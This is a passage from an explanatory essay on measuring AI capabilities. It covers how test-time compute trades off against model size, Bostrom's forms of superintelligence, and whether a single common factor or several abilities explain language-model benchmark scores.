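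For a fair comparison, both models had the same total computation, including training. A model with N parameters uses about 6N operations for each token it is trained on and 2N for each token it produces. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small one can therefore multiply its usual computation per answer by

M + 3(M − 1) / R

Here R is the number of tokens the model will produce in use, divided by the number in its training data. Snell and colleagues tried three values of R. With M = 14, the formula allows the small model about 258 times its usual computation when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22. A heavily used small model gets much less extra computation per answer because the computation saved on training is spread over far more answers.

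On easy and medium questions, or when R was low, extra test-time compute usually did better than the larger model. On hard questions, or when R was high, the larger model usually won. Extra test-time compute barely helped on the hardest questions. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by how often the small model got it right in 2,048 attempts.

The comparison favours the small model because it leaves out the compute that model's method uses to estimate how hard a question is, and because it gives the larger model no extra attempts. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected test-time compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether search can replace missing facts.

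PaLM 2 is old, and many newer models write long reasoning before they answer. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) estimated how much that reasoning helps compared with using a larger model. They had one large model answer the same prompts once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and trained small models on one set of answers or the other. The table gives the average scores on open-ended mathematics questions.

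| Parameters (billions) | Trained on plain answers | Trained on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| 1.5 | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 7 | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| 14 | 53.6 | 74.7 |

The 3-billion-parameter model with reasoning scored slightly higher than the 14-billion-parameter model without it. But the computation for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and reasoning made answers to open-ended questions about seven times as long. By that estimate, the small model's answers took about 1.5 times as much computation as the large model's (3 × 7 = 21 units versus 14).

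When Boizard and colleagues compared models at equal computation, a larger model answering without reasoning was usually the better choice. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended questions, and mainly for models with at least 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about programming, a 3-billion-parameter model with reasoning scored similarly to a 7-billion-parameter model without it, but used ten times as much computation per answer.

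Some of that computation was wasted. The reasoning behind wrong answers was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the reasoning behind right ones, but stopping long reasoning early lowered accuracy enough to cancel the saving. The disadvantage in training computation shrank as the models grew, so these rates may not apply to models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

The rate also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one long line of reasoning with a majority vote over several shorter ones, using a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The single line needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but the vote could reach it 1.6 times as fast because its attempts ran at the same time.

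Theory gives further reasons not to expect a single rate. In the simplified model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra attempts are a better use of resources than extra training if the program that scores the candidates does so well and the task is easy enough. Their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. In another simplified model, from *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), training increases the benefit of each further attempt, up to a point, so extra training then helps more than its direct effect on the first answer.

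None of these language-model studies shows how much additional search can replace a given amount of knowledge when other abilities are held fixed. A larger model usually knows more, but it may also frame problems better and choose better ideas to pursue.

### Where nothing else will do

Search can replace a missing fact when the reasoner can test enough guesses. Someone who doesn't know a lock's random four-digit code can try all 10,000 possibilities, if the lock allows it. If the lock shuts down after three wrong codes, the chance of opening it is 3 in 10,000, however fast or clever the person is.

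Each try also gives a little information, because the lock either opens or stays shut. Search worked in the first case only because the tries kept supplying new information. Someone who isn't allowed to touch the lock can't learn the code just by thinking about it, no matter how long they spend.

A solver can deduce the angles of a hexagon from what they already know, but nothing can substitute for a missing fact that the reasoner can neither deduce nor test. The doctor can't deduce from the man's leg that he has a flight tomorrow, so she has to ask him or see his ticket. The value of information measures what she gains by doing so.

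Information can't always replace search either. Anyone can learn the rules of chess, and those rules determine the best opening move, but nobody has worked out what it is. Extra attempts also don't help when none of them can succeed, as with the dominoes on the damaged chessboard.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers substitution on a much larger scale. He uses the word "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains, and he distinguishes three forms:

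- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom imagines a planet like Earth with a million times as many people.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, somewhat as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

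The first form corresponds to speed, one of the six dimensions. The second mostly adds breadth of search, and it also adds information if its members know different things. The third would presumably include better insight and better judgement of which ideas to pursue, though Bostrom admits the concept is murky.

He argues that any of the three could in time develop the technology to create the other two. They therefore have the same "indirect reach", meaning what they could eventually achieve, but differ in "direct reach", meaning what they can do as they are. A speed superintelligence suits long chains of dependent steps, while a collective one suits work that divides into parts. Some problems may be solvable only by a quality superintelligence.

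Equal indirect reach is a weak kind of equivalence. Bostrom points out that present-day humans have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, provided that they eventually create one of any kind. Two reasoners can therefore have equal indirect reach even if one would answer a given question much better within a few days.

The argument also assumes that each form can manage the first step. If designing a better mind requires an idea that no member of a collective could have, adding similar members won't produce it. Even when the designer can find the idea, building the new system may require experiments and factories that take about as long no matter how fast the designer thinks.

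The forms are not interchangeable over a fixed period either. A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a person can do in a year the work of 1,000 people by taking their tasks one after another, but 1,000 people can't finish 1,000 year-long steps in a year if each step needs the result of the one before. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, concludes from such differences that a speed superintelligence could do at least as well as a comparable collective. It mentions a possible exception, because people in a group often have different knowledge and approaches, but adds that a single fast mind could also vary its approach over time.

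### When two ingredients work together

Two ingredients can substitute for each other, but they can also make each other more useful. The invented example below shows the percentage of tasks that each of two models solves when an experimenter gives it documents, more search, or both.

| | Unaided | With documents | With more search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 25 | 70 |
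| Model B | 10 | 45 | 50 | 60 |

For model B, documents and search are largely substitutes. Documents add 35 points on their own but only 10 once the model has more search, perhaps because it can then derive most of what they contain.

Model A needs both. With only the documents, it may have the right formula but stop before it has worked through the calculation. With only more search, it has time for the calculation but lacks the formula. The size of the interaction is

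score with both − score with documents − score with search + score unaided

This is 70 − 20 − 25 + 10 = 35 points for model A and 60 − 45 − 50 + 10 = −25 points for model B. A positive figure means the ingredients help each other, and a negative one means they partly replace each other. Statistical models of ability differ in a related way. In compensatory models, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, while in non-compensatory models it can't.

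Documents add 10 points to model A's success if they come before search and 45 if they come after it. Search adds 15 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives 27.5 points for documents and 32.5 for search, which add up to the full gain of 60. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the profit from a joint venture.

The average is a convention for dividing a joint effect. Documents add either 10 or 45 points to model A's score, so no experiment would show them adding 27.5. A hospital whose model always has the patient's records should use 50 points as the gain from more search when it decides whether to pay for it, while a company with no documents to offer should use 15.

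The scale can even determine whether an interaction exists. Suppose a third model solves 10% of tasks unaided, 20% with documents, 30% with more search and 60% with both. Measured in percentage points, the interaction is 20. Measured in ratios, there is none, because documents double the score with or without the extra search.

When two ingredients interact, the size of one's contribution depends on the other, so anyone reporting a gain needs to state the conditions under which they measured it. An experimenter can still change one ingredient alone, for example by giving model A more documents while holding search fixed. Whether models that search well also tend to use documents well is a separate question, about differences between models, which an interaction doesn't answer.

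Testing every combination of six ingredients, each either present or absent, takes 2^6 = 64 conditions. The usual experiment adds each ingredient separately to an unaided model, which covers only seven of them, including the unaided model itself. For model A, such an experiment would show gains of 10 and 15 points but miss the combination that solves 70% of the tasks.

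## Whether one common factor explains benchmark scores

To find out whether models that search well also tend to use documents well, researchers have to compare many models on many tests. Large comparisons mostly use ordinary benchmark scores, and nearly all of them show that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Researchers often describe this pattern with a common factor, a single hidden quantity that accounts for much of the correlation among the scores.

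### From correlations to a common factor

In the invented example below, a large group of models has taken four tests. Each number is the correlation between the models' scores on two of the tests.

| | Algebra | Geometry | History | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| History | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Law | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis condenses such a correlation matrix. It first rescales every test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which gives the four tests a total variance of 4. It then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here each test gets a weight of 0.5, and the variance of the sum is

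1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.0

The first component accounts for 75% of the total variance. The second has to be uncorrelated with the first. It adds the two mathematics scores and subtracts the other two, so it is high for models that are better at mathematics than at history and law. Its variance is 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6, or 15% of the total. Two smaller components account for the remaining 10%.

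A loading is a weight that measures how strongly a test reflects a component or factor. In this example, it is the correlation between the test and the component. All four tests have a loading of 0.87 on the first component. On the second, the loading is 0.39 for the mathematics tests and −0.39 for the others.

When p tests have an average correlation of r and roughly equal loadings, the first component's share of the variance is

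share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

A large first component is therefore mostly another way of saying that the average correlation is high.

Factor analysis is a related method that separates the variance tests share from the variance specific to each test, including random error. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Some studies report a factor's share of the total variance and others report its share of the shared variance, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

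Researchers also need a rule for how many components to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps those with a variance above 1, the variance of a single test. Parallel analysis keeps those with more variance than random numbers would usually produce for the same number of models and tests. Both rules would keep only one component in the example, even though the tests form two groups. Likewise, a published study may report one factor because any others were too small to pass its rule.

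### Why human test scores go together

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, was the cause. The pattern has held across many kinds of tests and cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) states that human test scores correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

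Psychologists still disagree about why the scores correlate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes g as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from g as a real capacity that causes the correlation. Spearman believed in such a capacity and compared it to mental energy. Arthur Jensen later identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without any general capacity. Suppose a mind has 100 small processes that vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests then share 25 processes on average. If all the processes count equally, the correlation between the tests is the number they share divided by the number each uses, or 25/50 = 0.5, which is about what psychologists find between people's scores on different tests.

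Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. In a simple version, two abilities start from independent levels a and b, and each ends up with a fraction m of the other added to it:

x = a + m × y and y = b + m × x

If a and b vary equally, the correlation between x and y is 2m / (1 + m²). When m = 0.25, the correlation is 0.47, so moderate mutual help is enough to produce the figure for humans.

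A single capacity, overlapping processes, and abilities that strengthen one another can all produce the same correlation matrix. To choose among these explanations, psychologists need other evidence, such as whether training one ability improves another.

### The first studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models, including versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting text (31%) and reasoning (17%).

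The three factors were correlated with one another (0.22 to 0.51), and larger models scored higher on all of them. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). This suggests that a developer can raise one of these abilities while lowering another, although models with and without this training also differed in other ways.

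The three factors are uncertain because there were only slightly more models than tasks. One common measure of fit, which should be at least 0.95, was 0.70. A second method, which works better with small samples, supported a similar interpretation.

Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. They began with 3,862 from a public repository and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, well above the figure for humans, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath it but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

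Parallel analysis indicated a single factor for these data too, but a model with only that factor fitted badly. Ilić and Gignac got a good fit only after adding the knowledge-and-reading factor and allowing for pairs of tests that were especially similar.

The general factor was probably stronger because the tests were similar. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and none of the 12 measured spatial ability. The three knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. Long tests also have less random error, which raises correlations, and six of the 12 had more than 500 questions each, far more than a person could answer without tiring. Using only the six shortest tests lowered the average correlation to 0.63, still higher than in people.

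### Epoch's index and the component beneath it

Epoch AI has analyzed newer models and a wider range of tasks. It reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, calculated from models' ranks instead of their scores. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Because the benchmarks agree so well, Epoch combines them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, resembles item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of questions. A model's expected score rises with its capability C along an S-shaped curve:

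expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise around it. The method can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, if other models link the benchmarks they did take. Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks, so the index can still track progress after any one of them becomes too easy.

A single score cannot show all of a model's strengths. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch's own warning that a specialised model can get a low index score even if it is very capable in its field.

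To see what the index leaves out, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the underlying scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline by parallel analysis. Its largest weights were these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
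| The Agent Company | office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | predicting motion from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

A model scores high on this component if, relative to its general level, it is better at acting as an agent and worse at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A second component of this size could arise by chance, but a chance component would be less likely to sort the models so neatly by developer.

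Many scores were missing because few models had been tested on every benchmark. Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

### Why the percentages differ

The share of variance that the first component accounts for depends on which tests and models a study includes. Krakauer used five text-only benchmarks and 19 models that had scores on all of them, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026 for 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance in those scores.

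| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | not stated | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Other recent studies fall in the same range. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first component explains almost 70% of the variance, with up to three components passing parallel analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for a single factor. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though more than three quarters of the possible scores were missing. Among groups of models with scores on the same benchmarks, two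 factors explained over 90% of the variance. A model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted its other scores with a typical error of about four points.

A high percentage can also mean something else. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95% for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, but its description suggests that it rescaled each model's scores instead of each task's. If so, the 95% mainly means that the models did badly on the same tasks, and it is little evidence of whether a model that is good at one task is good at the others.

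The spread of release dates matters at least as much as the choice of tests. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so a sample that includes both will show high correlations. Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model lay above or below it. This lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. By the formula above, 77% on five tests corresponds to an average correlation of 0.71, which is what Krakauer found.

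When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop was −5.3 to 32.7. The unadjusted share was no more stable, rising from 74.5% to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration per model, which reduced the sample from 96 to 89.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks. Removing the part of each score that parameter count predicted lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the common factor in that sample therefore reflected model size, but a good deal of correlation remained.

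### Whether the common factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the common factor explains less of the variation in benchmark scores than it once did. On this account, developers all used to rely on larger models and more data, which improved every ability together. They then began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length. The evidence comes from separate analyses of four periods, using the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

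| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last row can't support the claim. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so three components must account for all of the variance. Even random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The variance reported for the second component, 1.88, is also too high, because the four tests have a total variance of 4 and the first component accounts for 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44.

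The drop between the two middle periods is better evidence. With GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, included as a fifth benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer considers this a real divergence, because models released within a few months of each other show almost no trend over time. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so general progress probably raised the earlier figure more.

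Seven models are also too few to compare the two percentages precisely. The percentages correspond to average correlations of 0.90 and 0.71, and a single correlation of 0.71 among seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.95. An average of ten correlations is somewhat more precise, but all ten come from the same seven models.

The decline could also occur without specialisation, as with the boxers in a single weight class. Suppose each score is a model's general ability plus an independent remainder, with variances of 9 and 1. The correlation between any two tests is then 9/10 = 0.90. If later models differ half as much in general ability, its variance falls to 2.25 and the correlation to 2.25/3.25 = 0.69. On five tests, the first component's share of the variance would drop from 92% to 75%, almost exactly the change that Krakauer found. Average scores rose from 59%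 to 80% between the two periods, so the better models had less room to score above the others.

As Krakauer added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component on the four benchmarks always explained more than 90% of the variance. Early models dominate that sample, so they could hide a late decline. Zhu's figure of 79% comes from different benchmarks, so we can't use it to tell whether the factor has weakened, but it shows that a dominant first component was still present in July 2026.

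### What remains after removing the factor

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks and examined the remaining correlations. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off masked by general ability, in which models gain in one area and lose in another.

Most of that negative average follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46. If the weights were exactly equal, removing the component would be the same as subtracting each model's average from its five rescaled scores. Each model's remaining scores would then add up to zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark would have to be below it on at least one other.

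If v is the variance of each leftover score and c is the average covariance between two of them, the variance of their sum is

5v + 20c = 0

because each of the five scores pairs with four others. Hence c = −v/4, and the average correlation is c/v = −0.25. For p tests it is −1/(p − 1). The result would be the same if every score were general ability plus pure chance, with no trade-off anywhere. Krakauer's −0.24 is therefore about what anyone should expect.

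But the arithmetic fixes only the average of the ten correlations. Without further structure, all ten should lie near −0.25, and some are far from it.

| Benchmarks | After removing the first component | After removing only the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 | 0.47 |

The right-hand column, which doesn't subtract the first component, shows the same grouping. MATH goes with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K goes with HumanEval. This pattern still needs an explanation, even though the second component accounted for only 6.6% of the variance. The positive 0.47 shows that models good at GSM8K still tended to be good at GPQA Diamond, so the −0.80 doesn't mean that progress on one hinders progress on the other.

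Krakauer suggests that MATH and GPQA Diamond require reasoning while the other pair requires reliable execution. But MATH and GPQA Diamond were also harder, and a difference in difficulty can split benchmarks into two groups even if they all measure a single ability. For example, on Epoch's curve with a = 1, three models with capabilities of −1, 2 and 5 would score 27%, 88% and 99% on an easy benchmark (D = 0), and 2%, 27% and 88% on a hard one (D = 3). The middle model is 11 points behind the best one on the easy benchmark and 61 points behind on the hard one, so it seems to be especially good at easy questions, even though the models differ in only one ability.

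One remedy is to convert each score p to ln(p / (1 − p)) before the analysis, which straightens the curves. When Zhu did this, the largest factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 91.8%, so some of the apparent separation between abilities may come from the shape of the scale. Applying the same conversion to Krakauer's scores would help show how much of the grouping is due to difficulty.

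### One deep ability or many that rise together

Epoch describes two worlds that would each produce a strong common factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Customers want models that can do everything, so developers improve them all, and the scores still rise together.

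AI systems have shown both narrow and general ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text, yet they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

Benchmark scores alone barely distinguish one common ability from separate abilities that improve over the same period. Suppose mathematics and coding have nothing in common, but developers improve both every year, and a model's release date accounts for 60% of the variance in each score. The scores will then correlate at 0.6 (√0.6 × √0.6). In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47 to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark.

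Controlling for release date doesn't settle whether one common factor explains benchmark scores. A developer with more money can buy better data for both mathematics and coding, so scores on the two can still be correlated among models of the same age, even if no common ability underlies them.

By Thomson's argument, benchmarks could share a strong common factor even if the six dimensions are independent, because almost every benchmark mixes several of them. Suppose the dimensions vary independently and equally across models. One benchmark depends on search, information, insight and judgement of what is wanted, and another depends on the same dimensions but with creativity in place of insight. The two benchmarks share three of their four dimensions, so their scores correlate at 0.75, close to the median that Epoch found.

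Epoch regards its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, but this focus did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also supports this view, although such training might improve performance in other areas too.

However, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that two sets of mathematics word problems ranked models more consistently after every model had practised the kind of task involved, using a method that needs no training examples with answers. Some of their disagreement before practice therefore reflected which tasks each model was used to. But both sets tested mathematics, so the result provides little evidence about whether mathematics and, say, office work depend on one ability.

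Epoch proposes testing whether scores on an unusual new benchmark also follow the common factor. If the factor reflects a deep general ability, they should, even if no developer has prepared for the benchmark. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias any collection of unusual tests.

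Comparing models released at about the same time would remove most of the shared progress, and Zhu recommends it for buyers too. Krakauer's two middle periods come close to this. In both, all the scores together still had a strong first component, which suggests that release dates don't fully explain the correlation. A better sample would contain dozens of models with similar release dates and training budgets, all from within a few months, so that neither factor could produce the correlation.

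Testing one model at several effort settings would remove differences in training. The table uses invented numbers to show how two changes to the same model could affect its scores, in percentage points.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing it with next year's model | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Raising its reasoning effort | +10 | +8 | 0 |

Across many years of models, these three scores would correlate strongly and a single factor would describe them well. But that factor combines things that can change separately, since more reasoning improves mathematics without improving recall (second row). If more reasoning raised all three scores equally, that would fit the deep world better but wouldn't prove it, because every test might benefit from more search.

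Some of the necessary data already exist, because Epoch AI records the effort setting with many of its benchmark scores. But its component analysis kept only each model's best score across settings, and Zhu's analysis mixed differences between settings with differences between models. Separating the two kinds of difference would require running the same models on the same benchmarks at every setting.

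## Statistical models with several separate abilities

A common factor gives each model one number, so two models with the same number look alike even if one knows more and the other reasons better. Multidimensional item response theory gives each model a number for each of several abilities, and lets every benchmark depend on those abilities in its own proportions. The usual formula is

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(Σ a_k θ_k − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

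Here θ_k is the model's level of ability k, and a_k is the benchmark's loading on that ability, or how much the ability counts. Σ means the sum of a_k θ_k over all the abilities. The guessing floor, c, is 0.25 for questions with four options and zero for open-ended ones. The difficulty, b, is the sum a model needs to score halfway between the floor and full marks. With one ability and no guessing, this is the curve used in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

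Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, apply this formula to whole benchmarks and fix c in advance. Researchers have to estimate everything else on the right-hand side (the abilities, loadings and difficulties) together from a table of scores alone, so many different answers are possible.

### Whether a strength can offset a weakness

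The formula is compensatory, meaning that a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Suppose a science exam with four options per question has loadings of 1 on knowledge and 1 on reasoning, and a difficulty of 2. A model with 2 units of each ability and a model with 4 units of knowledge and none of reasoning both have a total of 4, so both should score 91%.

In the non-compensatory form, a model needs every ability at once. Each ability gets its own curve and its own difficulty, and the formula multiplies the curves:

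expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂))

If both loadings and both difficulties are 1, the balanced model now scores 65% and the lopsided one 44%. More knowledge could not raise the lopsided model's score above 45%, because its weak reasoning limits the product. A semi-compensatory form falls between the sum and the product, and adds interaction terms to the sum.

The non-compensatory form seems closer to the experiments in which a model with the right formula still failed because it stopped too early, but it is harder to fit. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried all three forms on a large table of benchmark scores, the non-compensatory version never converged. The semi-compensatory version converged only under heavy constraints, and it predicted scores less well than the compensatory form.

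This is weak evidence that abilities compensate for one another, because a benchmark's score is an average over many questions. If half the questions need only facts and half need only reasoning, good recall can make up for bad reasoning in the total score, even though it can't on any single question.

### Turning the axes

Suppose scores on three benchmarks depend on a model's knowledge (K) and reasoning (R). One researcher describes each model by K and R. Another describes each model by its general level, G = (K + R)/2, and its tilt towards knowledge, T = (K − R)/2.

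| Benchmark | Total in terms of K and R | The same total in terms of G and T |
|---|---|---|
| Facts quiz | K | G + T |
| Logic puzzles | R | G − T |
| Science exam | K + R | 2G |

A model with K = 3 and R = 1 has G = 2 and T = 1. Its totals are 3, 1 and 4 in either description, so the expected scores are the same too. Since this holds for every model, no table of scores on these benchmarks, however large, could show which researcher has found the "real" abilities. Statisticians call this the rotation problem, because it is like turning the axes of a map while all the towns stay where they are. (In this example the scale changes as well.)

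Cai and colleagues note that the same is true for any number of abilities. Any reversible change of axes leaves the probability of the observed scores unchanged if the loadings are adjusted to match. Better predictions can therefore show that a table of scores needs two dimensions instead of one, but not what those dimensions are.

Researchers have to add a rule to choose among the possible axes. Ruling out negative loadings would exclude G and T, because the logic puzzles have a loading of −1 on T. It would still allow K and R − K, since the three totals are then K, K + (R − K) and 2K + (R − K). A common alternative is varimax, which keeps the axes at right angles and rotates them until each has a few high loadings and many near zero. The rotated axes are easier to name, but they fit the data no better than the original ones.

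Cai and colleagues prefer anchor benchmarks, which are assumed to depend on a single ability. If the facts quiz measures only knowledge and the logic puzzles measure only reasoning, K and R are the only abilities that remain. Researchers choose the anchors based on expertise or earlier studies, so this method recovers the abilities they were already confident they could test separately.

### Four axes for models and people

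In September 2026, the Policy Lab extended the Epoch index to four abilities. Its data cover models from 2022 to the summer of 2026 and nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. The lab treated each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate test taker. It named each ability after the benchmarks that most nearly depend on it alone.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
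|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (abstract and visual puzzles) |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | chemistry and biology questions, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval (long tasks) |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar older tests |

The lab left out one score at a time and predicted it from the rest. The four-axis model predicted the missing scores better than a single-axis model did, by about 1,000 points on the lab's measure of accuracy. The uncertainty in that difference was 33 points, so the gain is far too large to be due to chance.

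Part of the benefit of a second axis may come from including people in the sample. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and score close to chance on graduate-level science, while many models show the opposite pattern. Even skilled generalists score 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is below chance. No single axis can place people above models on one kind of test and below them on the other, so a second axis would help even if models differed from one another only in their general level.

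The lab's table of scores is only 6% full, and the average test taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the unassisted four-axis model ended with two different sets of axes. The lab then assumed that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and that a committee is at least as good as any of its members, but the runs still produced different axes. They all produced the same set only after the lab also assumed that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, and by more when the releases are further apart in time. With three axes and the same assumptions, the runs again ended with different sets.

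These assumptions improved the predictions by about 107 points, much less than the extra dimensions did. The scores themselves therefore support having several dimensions, but these four depend partly on what the lab assumed.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, on average 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 1.6 units higher on legacy question answering. They also moved 18 older or small models on the agentic axis. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well but lead to different conclusions about how the best models compare with people. In the six runs, the best models have probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence, but in the four they haven't. On agentic tasks, the best models are just reaching the level of skilled generalists in the six runs and are about to pass every human group in the four. The lab has only a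 handful of human scores on such tasks, and collecting more would probably settle this sooner than a better statistical method would.

The legacy axis mostly groups tests that people stopped using at about the same time. Researchers last ran the eight benchmarks that define it most purely on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which scored around 90%. No leading model of 2026 has a score on any of these benchmarks, so its position on the axis comes from the assumption about model families.

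### What grows with size

Researchers need fewer assumptions when the table is fuller. The Open LLM Leaderboard ran thousands of downloadable models on the same six benchmarks and published their answers to each question. It stopped accepting models on 13 March 2025, so studies based on it include no newer models. Many of its entries are modified copies of a few original models.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used more than 4,000 of these models. They compared six structures and chose one called a bifactor model, in which every question depends on a general ability g and on one ability s specific to its benchmark:

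chance of a correct answer = σ(a_g g + a_s s − b)

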